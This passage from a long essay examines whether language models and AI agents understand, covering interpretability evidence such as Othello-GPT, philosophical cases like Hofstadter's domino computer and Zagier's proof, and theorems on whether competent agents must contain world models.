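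The researchers also disabled this mechanism, and then everything except it, at various points in training. They found that the rotations had formed gradually while the network still relied on its memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped when those answers faded. The network began as something like LOOK-UP and ended as something like EQUATION. This change happened only when training penalised large weights, which pushed the network towards simpler solutions.

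### A mixture in one network

Large language models rarely use one neat mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 using several mechanisms at once. One estimates that the answer is around 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and a third finds that it ends in 95. Together they give 95. None of them is ordinary addition, though finding the last digit is roughly what children learn to do at school.

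Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms which found that a model had a mechanism for handling logical form correctly, whatever the subject. But worse mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the statements are, can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

They call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and other evidence suggests such mixes are widespread. Merullo and colleagues separated the weights that matter across many inputs from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second group mostly stopped a model from reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning.

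Beckmann and Queloz reject a yes-or-no answer to whether language models understand, because the same model may apply a principle to one task, recite the answer to another, and do both at once on a third. It makes more sense to ask which mechanisms handle a particular task and which tier of understanding they reach. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can also notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler explanation that covers more cases, whereas language models seem to have little central control of that kind.

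Beckmann and Queloz's position fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's next answer, because a long record of right answers does not show which mechanisms produced them. They accept this, and conclude that such a record justifies less trust in a language model than it would in a person.

### Structure that does nothing

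The most serious objection to this view is that a network can contain an excellent internal model and never use it. Mitchell points out that nobody understands well what reads such a model inside a brain or a network. A good probe result may show that the researcher can read the model without showing that the network uses it.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether language models can pick up an unfamiliar structure from their prompt and then work with it. The models often encoded the structure in their activations, but it was frequently "inert", meaning they couldn't use it to predict the next word or do a new task. Inert structure fails the second condition in Yildirim and Paul's definition, so it doesn't count as a world model.

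*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) shows that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use structure that they have encoded but would otherwise leave unused. The task is similar, with the names of fruits standing for points in a network of paths. The model sees a list of fruits that someone would pass on a random walk, and has to infer which points are connected and then use that layout in a different task. The same structure may therefore be unused under one prompt and used under another, which makes it hard to say what a model understands without also saying what was in the prompt.

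Defenders of the structure account reply that researchers can test whether a model uses an internal structure by changing that structure. If Othello-GPT's internal board did nothing, changing it would not change the model's moves. Changing it did change the moves, and the new moves fitted the altered board, so the reply is a good one for Othello-GPT.

Interventions prove less than that reply suggests, though. When Nanda and colleagues repeated theirs on 1,000 late positions, it still worked, with only 0.112 errors on average. But late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the full board. Changing its representation of the board can evidently change its moves even when it may have another way of finding them. To show that the network needs this representation, researchers would have to erase it and see whether the network can still play legally. Millière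 and Buckner describe a similar experiment on grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural made a language model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

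## The view that simulation falls short of understanding

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that a network might pass all these tests and still not understand. Passing would show that the network has an accurate model of its world, uses that model and needs it. By a world model, Gupta and Pruthi mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They deny only that having such a model is enough for understanding, and they leave open that an AI system might come to understand in some other way.

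They also decline to define understanding, because they think any definition would only shift the argument to the words used in it. Instead, they take three cases from philosophy in which a perfect simulation seems to fall short of understanding. They chose these cases because the gap between simulation and understanding is widest there, and they accept that other views of understanding may suit world models better.

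### Why one domino stays up

The first case, from Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), is an imaginary computer made of dominoes. A spring stands each domino up again shortly after it falls, so a chain can carry one signal after another. The chains split, join and loop in a layout that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone sets 641 dominoes end to end in an "input stretch" and tips the first one. The falling dominoes then test possible divisors. A signal runs down the "divisor stretch" if one of them divides the number, or down the "prime stretch" if none does.

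With 641 dominoes in the input stretch, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. Suppose someone asks why one of them stayed up. A simulation can show that it stayed up because its neighbours did, and so on back along the chain, but this means only that nothing set off by the first domino ever reached it. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this account is accurate, but they think it misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. They add that no amount of tracking dominoes could reveal that.

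*Going loopy over consciousness*, Physics World's review of Hofstadter's book, calls the argument inescapable on the grounds that there is no good reason to treat explanations in terms of small parts as more fundamental. It also reports that Hofstadter later disowns the argument because he holds that physical law alone is enough to determine what happens. His reason need not count against Gupta and Pruthi's view, since physical law can determine every fall without giving an observer the most useful explanation.

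A defender of the ability account will ask what the simulator predicts for 642 dominoes. If the simulator is accurate, adding one domino to the input stretch makes the rollout end with a signal in the divisor stretch, because 642 is even. When another is added, the divisor stretch stays still again, because 643 is prime. The simulator can predict the result correctly for any number the machine has room for, so it meets Woodward's criterion, which requires right answers across a range of changed conditions, including some that change the outcome.

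On Woodward's criterion, the simulator understands how this domino machine works, and a person who knows only that the machine tests for primes understands what it computes, because each can handle changes that the other can't. If someone glued down one domino in the middle of a loop, the simulator could predict the result but the person could not. If someone rebuilt the machine out of marbles and ramps, the person would know that 641 should still come out as prime, but a simulator of dominoes would be no use.

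The person and the simulator still differ when asked which numbers would make the domino fall. The person can answer that every number with a divisor other than 1 and itself would. The simulator has to go through the numbers one at a time and would never finish. The person also has a short cut for 641, because 26 × 26 is more than 641 and so only the nine primes up to 23 need to be tried. Woodward's criterion, as stated earlier, requires a right answer to each question but not a rule that covers them all. De Regt's test, which requires seeing consequences in outline without exact calculation, comes closer to requiring the rule, as does Beckmann and Queloz's principled tier. The domino example therefore does not refute Woodward's criterion as an account of understanding how the machine behaves. If understanding the machine includes seeing what all its runs have in common, the criterion probably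 needs to be supplemented with De Regt's test or the principled tier.

### Checking a proof and seeing the point of it

Gupta and Pruthi then turn to mathematics. A world model of a proof would treat each line as a state and each inference as a transition. This is plausible because mathematicians can convert any valid proof into a computation. But such a model would only verify the proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and that until they know, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

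A proof published by Don Zagier in 1990 shows the difference well. In a single sentence, it proves that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof looks at all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

x² + 4yz = p,

where p is the prime. If p is 13, there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The argument then goes as follows.

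1. Zagier gives a rule that turns each triple into a triple from the same set, and that leads back to the start when applied twice. The rule therefore sorts the triples into pairs, apart from any that it leaves unchanged.
2. It leaves exactly one unchanged, (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), which for 13 is (1, 1, 3). The number of triples must therefore be odd.
3. A second rule swaps y and z. It also sorts the triples into pairs, but an odd number of triples can't all pair up, so at least one must have y equal to z. For 13, this is (3, 1, 1).
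4. For that triple, p = x² + 4y², which is x² + (2y)². So 13 = 3² + 2².

The first rule has three cases, one of which changes (x, y, z) to (x + 2z, z, y − x − z). Anyone comfortable with algebra can check that it works, but the proof gives no hint of where the rule came from. Gupta and Pruthi note that many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but still struggle to understand it.

Gupta and Pruthi describe what is missing using some of the abilities that the philosopher Jeremy Avigad listed in 2008. Someone who understands a proof can pick out its key steps, explain why those steps were natural ones to try, and outline the strategy. A system that only tracks valid steps could confirm that the first rule leaves one triple unchanged. But according to Gupta and Pruthi, it could not identify this as the crucial step, explain why anyone would choose this set of triples, or see that the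 proof works by counting one set in two ways.

That is true of a program that only checks steps, but Avigad's list is hard to use against the ability account. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that understanding mathematics consists in having abilities like those on the list, and sets aside whether a student, an algorithm or a neural network has them. On this view, a system with all of these abilities would understand the proof, however it worked inside. Avigad also counts the ability to discover the proof, and others like it, as part of understanding it. AI systems were already producing new mathematical results with only modest help when Avigad wrote, so they have at least some of that ability.

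What-if questions also cover more of a proof than Gupta and Pruthi suggest. *Formal Proof* (Calude and Müller, 2009) lists twenty "symptoms" of understanding a proof, and a few of them are close to what-if questions. For example, someone who understands a proof can say where it needs a certain assumption and what changes without it. Zagier's proof assumes that p is prime. If p is instead 21, which also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 but is not prime, there are four triples, and the first rule leaves two of them unchanged, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). Because four is even, the second rule can pair up all the triples. It does, and 21 is not the sum of two squares.

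A step-checker could discover this by trying 21, just as the domino simulator could try 642, but seeing why it happens takes more than trying a case. The first rule leaves a triple unchanged only if x equals y, and then p equals x(x + 4z). If p is prime, x has to be 1, so there is only one such triple. But 21 is also 3 × 7, so x can also be 3, which gives a second triple.

Even this does not fully answer Poincaré, who wanted to know why the steps come in the order they do. In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, which a step-checker never needs to know. The plan is a tree of goals and smaller goals, and the reader has to work out both the tree and the reasons for each choice in it. The order of these choices can differ from the order of the steps. For example, to prove that n² + 3n is always even,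 an author might first decide to treat even and odd values of n separately. The last line of the proof, which joins the two cases, belongs to that first decision. Similarly, a traveller often chooses a bus to the airport late in planning a trip but takes it near the start.

A world model does not choose steps, but an agent that plans by simulation does. It takes a step because the simulations that began with it had the best outcomes. This gives the agent at least a thin answer to Poincaré's question of why a step comes where it does: the alternatives it tried did not lead to anything useful. Hamami and Morris accept that authors often find their plans by long trial and error, and that readers can construct a good plan for a proof that someone found partly by luck. The argument from proofs is therefore stronger against a world model on its own than against an agent that searches with one.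 But an agent that could say only that the alternatives failed would still not have explained the idea of Zagier's proof.

### The problem Bohr was solving

The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 proposal that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom gives off the difference in energy as light. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts, which gives red light. A jump from the fourth to the second releases 2.55, which gives blue-green light. No jump releases an amount in between, so hydrogen's spectrum has sharp lines with gaps between them.

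A simulation of Bohr's atom would produce the spectral lines of hydrogen. But the philosopher Karl Popper held that people who learn only about the electron's fixed orbits and the jumps between them don't understand the theory as the solution to a problem. They also need to know that physicists had already seen the lines and could not explain them. Without that, the fixed orbits look arbitrary. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a system could simulate the jumps perfectly and still not grasp why they matter.

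This is the weakest of the three cases because it changes what the system is supposed to understand. A world model of hydrogen is about atoms, while Popper was writing about a theory of atoms and why someone proposed it. A chemist can understand hydrogen very well from modern quantum mechanics, which replaced Bohr's incorrect orbits, without knowing what puzzled Bohr.

It is also hard to say which problem a person needs to know about. According to the historian John Heilbron in *Bohr's first theories of the atom*, Bohr's method was to find and exploit failures of theory. Classical physics could not explain the spectral lines, and it also implied that an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. Someone might know about one of these failures but not the other, and so only partly understand Bohr's theory.

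Popper's demand can be put as a what-if question: would Bohr have needed fixed orbits if hot hydrogen glowed in every colour? A model of how scientists choose theories might be able to answer this, but a simulator of electrons can't, because the question changes the evidence Bohr had to explain rather than the position of an electron.

### Making primality part of the model

Gupta and Pruthi themselves raise a more general reply, that they may have given the world model the wrong states. A richer model of the domino computer could include "641 is prime" as a state, connected to the states of the dominoes. A richer model of Bohr's theory could include the spectral lines.

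They answer that this would save the view by making it impossible to refute. If a state can be anything, including a strategy or a motive, a defender can explain away every failure of understanding by adding another state. The explanation would also come entirely from the states, so the view would claim only that world models capture understanding if someone has already "put understanding into the states".

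This argument works well against the claim that all understanding consists in having some world model, but much less well against a claim about a particular network, because researchers can test that. Suppose someone trains a network to predict the dominoes and claims that it represents whether the input has a divisor. Researchers could check this with a probe and an intervention, as they did for Othello-GPT's board. If the probe failed on new numbers, or if altering the network's activity did not change its prediction, that would be evidence against the claim.

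It is also hard to say which states are too abstract. Gupta and Pruthi accept that a model of a board game tracks the squares and ignores the grain of the wood, so they already allow some abstraction. Primality is further removed from the physical details, but not obviously different in kind. And nobody adds states by hand to a learned model. If a network were too small to track thousands of dominoes, its best way to predict the last one might be to work out whether the number is prime.

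Even on this reply, a simulator that predicts every domino correctly is missing something if it has no state for primality. Correct predictions about dominoes therefore don't guarantee that the simulator has the more abstract state. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network or ask it different questions, such as the one about marbles. Gupta and Pruthi are right that having a world model is not always enough, but they go too far in saying that tracking states could never reveal primality.

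### Where a model came from

Some people would still hesitate to say that a system understands even if its model contained all the right concepts, because they also care how it got them. Chen and colleagues know of nobody who has turned this requirement into a general account of understanding. People who defend the requirement mostly write about language. On one view, the name "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects the people who use it to the man. A language model might then refer to him too, because it learned from text that some of those people wrote. Critics reply that text is not enough. Some require grounding, by which they mean a connection to the world through perception and movement. Others require an intention to communicate, which they think language models lack. A related idea, embodiment, gives a role to having a body that interacts with the world.

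The right history connects a label or an internal state to one thing rather than another. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". You can find out that the label refers to strawberries by looking at what the training photographs showed and what the people who labelled them had in mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, which people there also call "water". Someone on Twin Earth could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth and still be thinking about a different substance.

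If understanding requires a particular history, better prediction cannot supply it, because a system's predictions depend only on its current state. Suppose one robot learned about ice by walking on frozen ponds, and a second got an identical network by chance from a random number generator. The two would make the same predictions about every pond, and making the second more accurate would not change its history.

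Most real agents can meet this requirement without much difficulty. A robot's camera connects it to the ice, so on this point it does better than a system trained only on text about ice, though Searle would not have accepted a camera as enough. People can also provide the connection, for example by labelling pictures. If an agent is supposed to understand the virtual world it operates in, contact with the virtual objects is enough.

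A model's history also affects how well it predicts. Chen and colleagues point out that repeatedly training models on other models' output can make performance collapse as the link with the original data is lost. But artificial data can also improve a system while weakening its link to the world. Someone who strictly believes that understanding requires the right history would have to say that such a system might predict ice better yet have a weaker claim to understand it. This is hard to believe about ice but easier to believe about a therapist's patient, because it matters which person the therapist understands.

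### Whether understanding requires experience

Conscious experience is a separate requirement, because even a system with an ideal history might feel nothing. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier philosophers tended to dismiss this requirement, but some recent ones think that consciously imagining things is essential to understanding. For example, you may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give you a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind. The philosopher Stephen Turner, who gave the earlier example of the mother, her daughter and love, takes a similar view. Others argue that AI systems don't understand because they have no experiences.

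A world model could correctly predict how a grieving man will sleep, eat and talk over the next month, but this wouldn't settle whether the model feels anything. Two systems might make identical predictions when only one of them has experiences. There is no widely accepted way to tell which one does, so this requirement is much harder to check than the one about history.

Part of what experience seems to add may be an ability. Someone who has seen the Sun and the Earth represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn can probably compare their sizes more easily than someone who has only memorised a number. Chen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that experience is needed to produce understanding but isn't part of it. Perhaps nobody can build a good model of love without having been in love, even though the understanding is the model itself. In that case, a system that somehow got the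 same model another way would also understand love. But if feeling grief is part of understanding a grieving person, which seems at least plausible, a system without feelings could not understand that person, however well it predicted their behaviour.

The argument that understanding requires experience is much weaker for dominoes and proofs. Avigad describes a proof about sums of squares that usually gives people an "aha moment" and pleases even experts. But Avigad explains the value of understanding by what it lets mathematicians go on to do.

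## Whether competent action shows that an agent has a world model

Rodney Brooks advised robot builders that the world is its own best model. A robot that can constantly observe its surroundings can react to what it sees, so it has little use for an internal model that may be wrong. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm by comparing the current temperature with the chosen one, without predicting anything. If all competent action were like this, we could not tell from an agent's success whether it had a world model.

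Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count that policy as a "model", even if it takes the same action in every state. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it proves much less. The paper's own theorem, about agents that can achieve many different goals, gives much better grounds for thinking that competence requires knowledge of how the world works.

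### Goals with many steps

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and a goal's depth n is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should choose based on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

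The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same margin applies to every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

Let P be the true probability of some transition. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the policy with different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ for which

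|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate therefore improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two outcomes before it knows which will happen. Suppose a robot slips on a patch of ice with probability 0.3 each time it crosses, but can always get up again. It can meet its goal by pressing a left-hand button and then slipping at most k times in 50 crossings, or by pressing a right-hand button and then slipping more than k times. Either way, it has to cross the patch 50 times.

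The robot can't control whether it slips, so it should press the button for the more likely result. If k is 5, that is the right-hand button, and if k is 40, the left-hand one. The chance of at most 14 slips is 0.447, and the chance of at most 15 is 0.569, so the best policy switches from right to left when k reaches 15. Someone who sees only which buttons the robot presses can estimate the chance of a slip by dividing 15 by 50, which gives 0.3.

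An imperfect robot may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely. With δ at 0.1, the results aren't close enough at k = 14 or k = 15 for the robot to make this mistake, so it still switches buttons at the same point. A higher failure rate would allow it to switch at any of several values of k, which is why δ appears in the bound.

Each crossing adds two links to the chain, one for reaching and crossing the patch and one for the result. The button adds one more, so a goal with 50 crossings has depth 101. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule.

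Brooks's advice also doesn't work for these goals, because the robot has to press a button before it first crosses and so can't wait to see what the ice does.

### Common events and rare ones

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.075 when P is 0.5, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. The actual error can be much smaller than this worst-case bound. In the slipping example, the bound is 0.068, but the estimate was exactly right. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same guarantee as the first agent if it can handle goals of depth 901.

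The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. When P is 0.001, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the recovered model may give the event no chance. Such an event has about a 95% chance of never happening in 50 crossings, so the robot should bet on "at most k" even when k is zero, exactly as it would if the event were impossible. The bound falls below P only when n exceeds about 2,200, or about 1,100 crossings.

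Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent may not have to learn some rare transitions. That is true in some environments, but other goals could reveal more. Suppose the robot also has a fair coin and can bet either on the rare event at the next crossing or on twelve heads in a row, which has a chance of one in 4,096. A competent robot must bet on the event if its chance is one in a thousand, and on the coin if the event is impossible. This goal has a depth of only 25, so the robot may need to know more than the published method recovers from its policy.

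### Agents that need less

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy for goals about the very next state puts no limit on the transition probabilities. Suppose turning left reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and turning right with probability 0.2. The agent should turn left, but it should also turn left if the first probability is 0.3, so it can choose correctly without knowing how good either action is, as long as it knows which is better. The formal proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is as good as any other.

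An agent that pursues one long-term goal falls somewhere in between. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much someone who starts out knowing nothing about the environment can learn from the best policy for a single reward. The amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions.

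There are 5²⁰ ways to assign one action to each state, and each is the best policy in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1 in 5²⁰ of those environments, which amounts to about 46 bits of information. The same 46 bits are just enough to record the best action for each state, while a full model of this environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. Excellent performance at one task is therefore weak evidence of a world model, and the strength of Richens and colleagues' theorem comes mostly from the range of goals.

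An agent can also show broad competence by coping with changes to its environment. In an example from Levine (2026), *Math for AI Safety*, a thermostat fails to cope when it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, because it then makes a cold room colder. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps making good decisions after a wide range of such changes and knows which change has happened.

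An agent needs to know more to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals. Suppose a barometer falls whenever a storm arrives. An agent can use that pattern to achieve many goals without knowing what causes what. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that a low reading does not cause a storm.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but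 the method still worked.

These results are weaker evidence about agents in general, because the researchers gave each agent an explicit world model, which it used to plan. The experiment shows that the recovery program can reconstruct that model from the agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

The recovery itself seems to have been close to perfect. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations of each action in each state. For an outcome with a one-in-five chance, an estimate from 100 observations will be off by about 0.03 on average. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' models, which would also explain why goals of depth 600 gave almost the same error as goals of depth 100.

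### Ice that breaks

The slipping robot can cross 50 times because it can always get up. The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, since the agent must be able to return and try the same action again. This excludes irreversible outcomes, including the fall through the ice on the pond.

Suppose the robot breaks through with probability p at each crossing and can't get out. It can fall at most once, so it should press the left-hand button whenever k is 1 or more, whatever p is. When k is zero, both buttons require it to survive the first 49 crossings, so the choice depends only on whether it is more likely to fall or stay up on the last one. Together, its choices reveal only whether p is above or below one half. A robot facing a 1% risk would press the same buttons as one facing a 45% risk, even though only the first should consider crossing.

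Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have evolved world models because they had to succeed at such tasks the first time, "perhaps due to risk of death". This may well be right, but the theorem as it stands can't support it, because their assumption rules out states with no way back, such as death.

The assumption is standard in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defends it by arguing that it excludes environments with permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. That seems too generous, because a robot on thin ice and a web agent about to submit an order both face realistic control problems in which they could take an action they can't undo.

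### What the later theorems relax

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as the failure rate δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that sometimes choose at random. With 50 crossings, a δ of 0.1 and an even chance of slipping, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

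Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the whole state. Even an agent to which every state looks the same must have the right probabilities to choose well. After its first choice, it can wander at random until it happens to have made enough crossings. Cifuentes keeps the assumption that every state is reachable, which guarantees that random wandering will eventually bring the agent back. The agent may achieve its goal without knowing that it has, because the goal is about the real state and the agent receives only observations. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could succeed without knowing any of the probabilities.

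Nayebi replaces the limit on failures at every goal with a limit on the average failure rate, which is a more realistic thing to measure. This has a cost. In the original theorem, longer goals can make the error as small as one likes, whereas with an average failure rate of 0.1, Nayebi's bound stays above 0.1 however long the goals are. For fully visible environments, Nayebi still assumes that every state is reachable. (The recovered model answers interventional questions, but not individual counterfactuals in general.)

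Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments are the ones that can apply to a robot on thin ice, because they don't require the agent to return and repeat anything, or every state to be reachable. The agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed sequence of actions, starting from its present situation. A simple bet on whether something will happen reveals only whether the agent treats it as more likely than not, so Nayebi offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. A robot that prefers a 40% lottery to a bet on falling, but prefers the bet to a 30% lottery, treats the risk as between 30% and 40%. With ten different lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

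This avoids the problem of irreversible outcomes, but it assumes more about what the agent can do. Choosing well between a fall and a series of lotteries is very close to answering a what-if question about falling, so it is less surprising that such an agent can predict falls than that an agent capable of long tasks must be able to predict slips. Nayebi also stresses that these theorems can't show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If none of the bets is about thin ice, good results on them don't show that the agent knows anything about thin ice.

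In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must keep in memory when it doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot reaches the same spot on the bank in a hard winter and in a mild one. The pond looks the same both times, but the robot should cross in the hard winter and go around in the mild one. If it does well enough in both winters, its memory at that spot must differ between them, perhaps because it has recorded how the ice sounded earlier. This result doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other, only that good policies reach the shared spot often enough. But it also establishes less, since the robot could remember "hard winter, cross" without estimating the risk. To recover the transition rule from memory, Yamin and colleagues need additional goals designed to test one-step predictions.

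Harwood and colleagues' result doesn't help with irreversible outcomes either, because their average over all possible environments gives no weight to those where some transition is strictly impossible.

### Information in the policy

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a real agent meets the theorem's conditions. A robot that has done a hundred household jobs well has not shown that it could choose correctly between slipping at most 14 times and slipping more often. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, and Cifuentes reduces it further, but people don't normally give robots these goals. Harwood and colleagues describe the whole class as unnatural. Success on ordinary tasks can suggest that an agent has this wider competence, but the theorem doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

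Even when an agent meets the conditions, the theorem shows only that its policy contains enough information to work out the transition rule. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment. Levine says the earlier theorem on changed environments likewise doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the causal model.

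An agent could follow a table like Block's that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could work out from its choices that the chance of slipping is 0.3. But no entry in the table represents that chance, and the agent never uses it. The observer has to test the agent with many values of k, find where its choice switches, and do the division.

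This may not trouble someone who holds an ability account. On that view, what matters is that the agent's choices reliably separate likelier events from less likely ones across a wide range of goals. The theorem shows that a broadly competent agent has this ability, at least for common events that it can recover from. It would be odd to praise the agent for handling all those goals but deny that it has any grasp of how likely events are.

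On a structure account, the theorem is a reason to look inside the agent. If a neural network produces the policy, the information must be somewhere in its activity, but it may be scattered across many narrow rules. Researchers would still need probes and interventions to find out whether the network represents the chance of slipping and uses it.

Brooks is therefore only partly wrong. A robot builder can still leave out a separate world model, and a robot with a few simple tasks may never need one. But a robot can handle every long goal in such an environment only if its policy reflects the likely effects of its actions fairly accurately.

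## Which what-if questions a predictive model can answer

The transition rule that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices can be used to predict what an action would do before the agent takes it, which answers an interventional question. Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in a past event had something been different, are harder, and data that settle interventional questions can leave them completely open. People often claim more for world models than answers to interventional questions. The position paper *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* argues that simulating alternative realities can give them "a true causal understanding of the world". *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes agents that "simulate counterfactual futures" before they commit to a course of action, but these simulations answer interventional questions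 because they are run before the agent acts.

### Seeing, doing and looking back

Let z be what a model can observe before an action, a the action, and u everything else that affects the result, such as the current under a boat. Together they determine the outcome y:

y = F(z, a, u).

The three questions about the commute belong to the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, which differ in the values of u they average over.

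1. **Seeing**, P(y | z, a), averages over whatever values of u went with a in the records.
2. **Doing**, P(y | z, do(a)), averages over all values of u in their usual proportions, because someone imposes a from outside.
3. **Looking back**, P(y_a′ | z, a, y), asks about a different action a′ after a has led to y, so it averages only over the values of u that could have produced what happened.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the three levels lead to different conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves all of them but kills everyone else who takes it. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones, so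 the drug looks good. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it, so the doctors were choosing well.

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this holds for almost all causal systems, meaning that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. With extra assumptions about how the system works, lower-level information can still be enough to answer a higher-level question.

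### An operator who can hear the ice

Suppose a robot learns about crossing a frozen pond from records of a human operator's decisions. On half of all mornings, the ice is thick and never breaks. On the rest, it is thin and breaks under the robot 80% of the time. The robot's camera shows only snow, but the operator can hear the ice, and sends the robot across on 90% of mornings when the ice is thick and 10% of mornings when it is thin.

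Nine out of ten recorded crossings therefore took place on thick ice, and only 8% ended in a fall. A world model trained on these records will predict a risk of 8%. But if the robot crosses whenever its own planner selects that route, without the help of the operator's hearing, the risk is 40%. With the travel times used earlier (10 chunks if the ice holds, 50 if it breaks and 20 for the detour), crossing takes an average of 13.2 chunks at a risk of 8% and 26 at a risk of 40%. A planner that relies on the model's prediction will therefore choose the ice, even though the detour is faster on average.

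This is confounding, because the thickness of the ice is a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. More records would only make the 8% estimate more precise. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) reduces the problem to two imaginary worlds. In both, a hidden coin flip sets the action to 0 or 1. The outcome copies the action in the first world and the coin in the second. The action and outcome therefore always match in the records of both worlds, but imposing action 1 gives outcome 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second.

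Hidden influences cause confounding only if they also affect the choice of action, as Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *WhatIf*. If the operator had relied on the camera too, thick and thin ice would have been equally common among the crossings, and the records would have given the correct figure of 40%. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it, which confounds the records, whereas an autopilot that steers from the same camera as the model does not.

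Engineers can record what the operator sensed, or let the robot choose some actions at random, although random trials are hard to justify when any one of them could destroy the robot. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) instead uses a statistical method that tries to correct for the hidden cause using other variables the planner can observe.

The records must also contain the actions in question. For example, records from an autopilot that never turns hard don't show what happens after a hard turn. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that if the person or program that produced the records nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, a model can learn to ignore the action it is given and predict what usually happens next.

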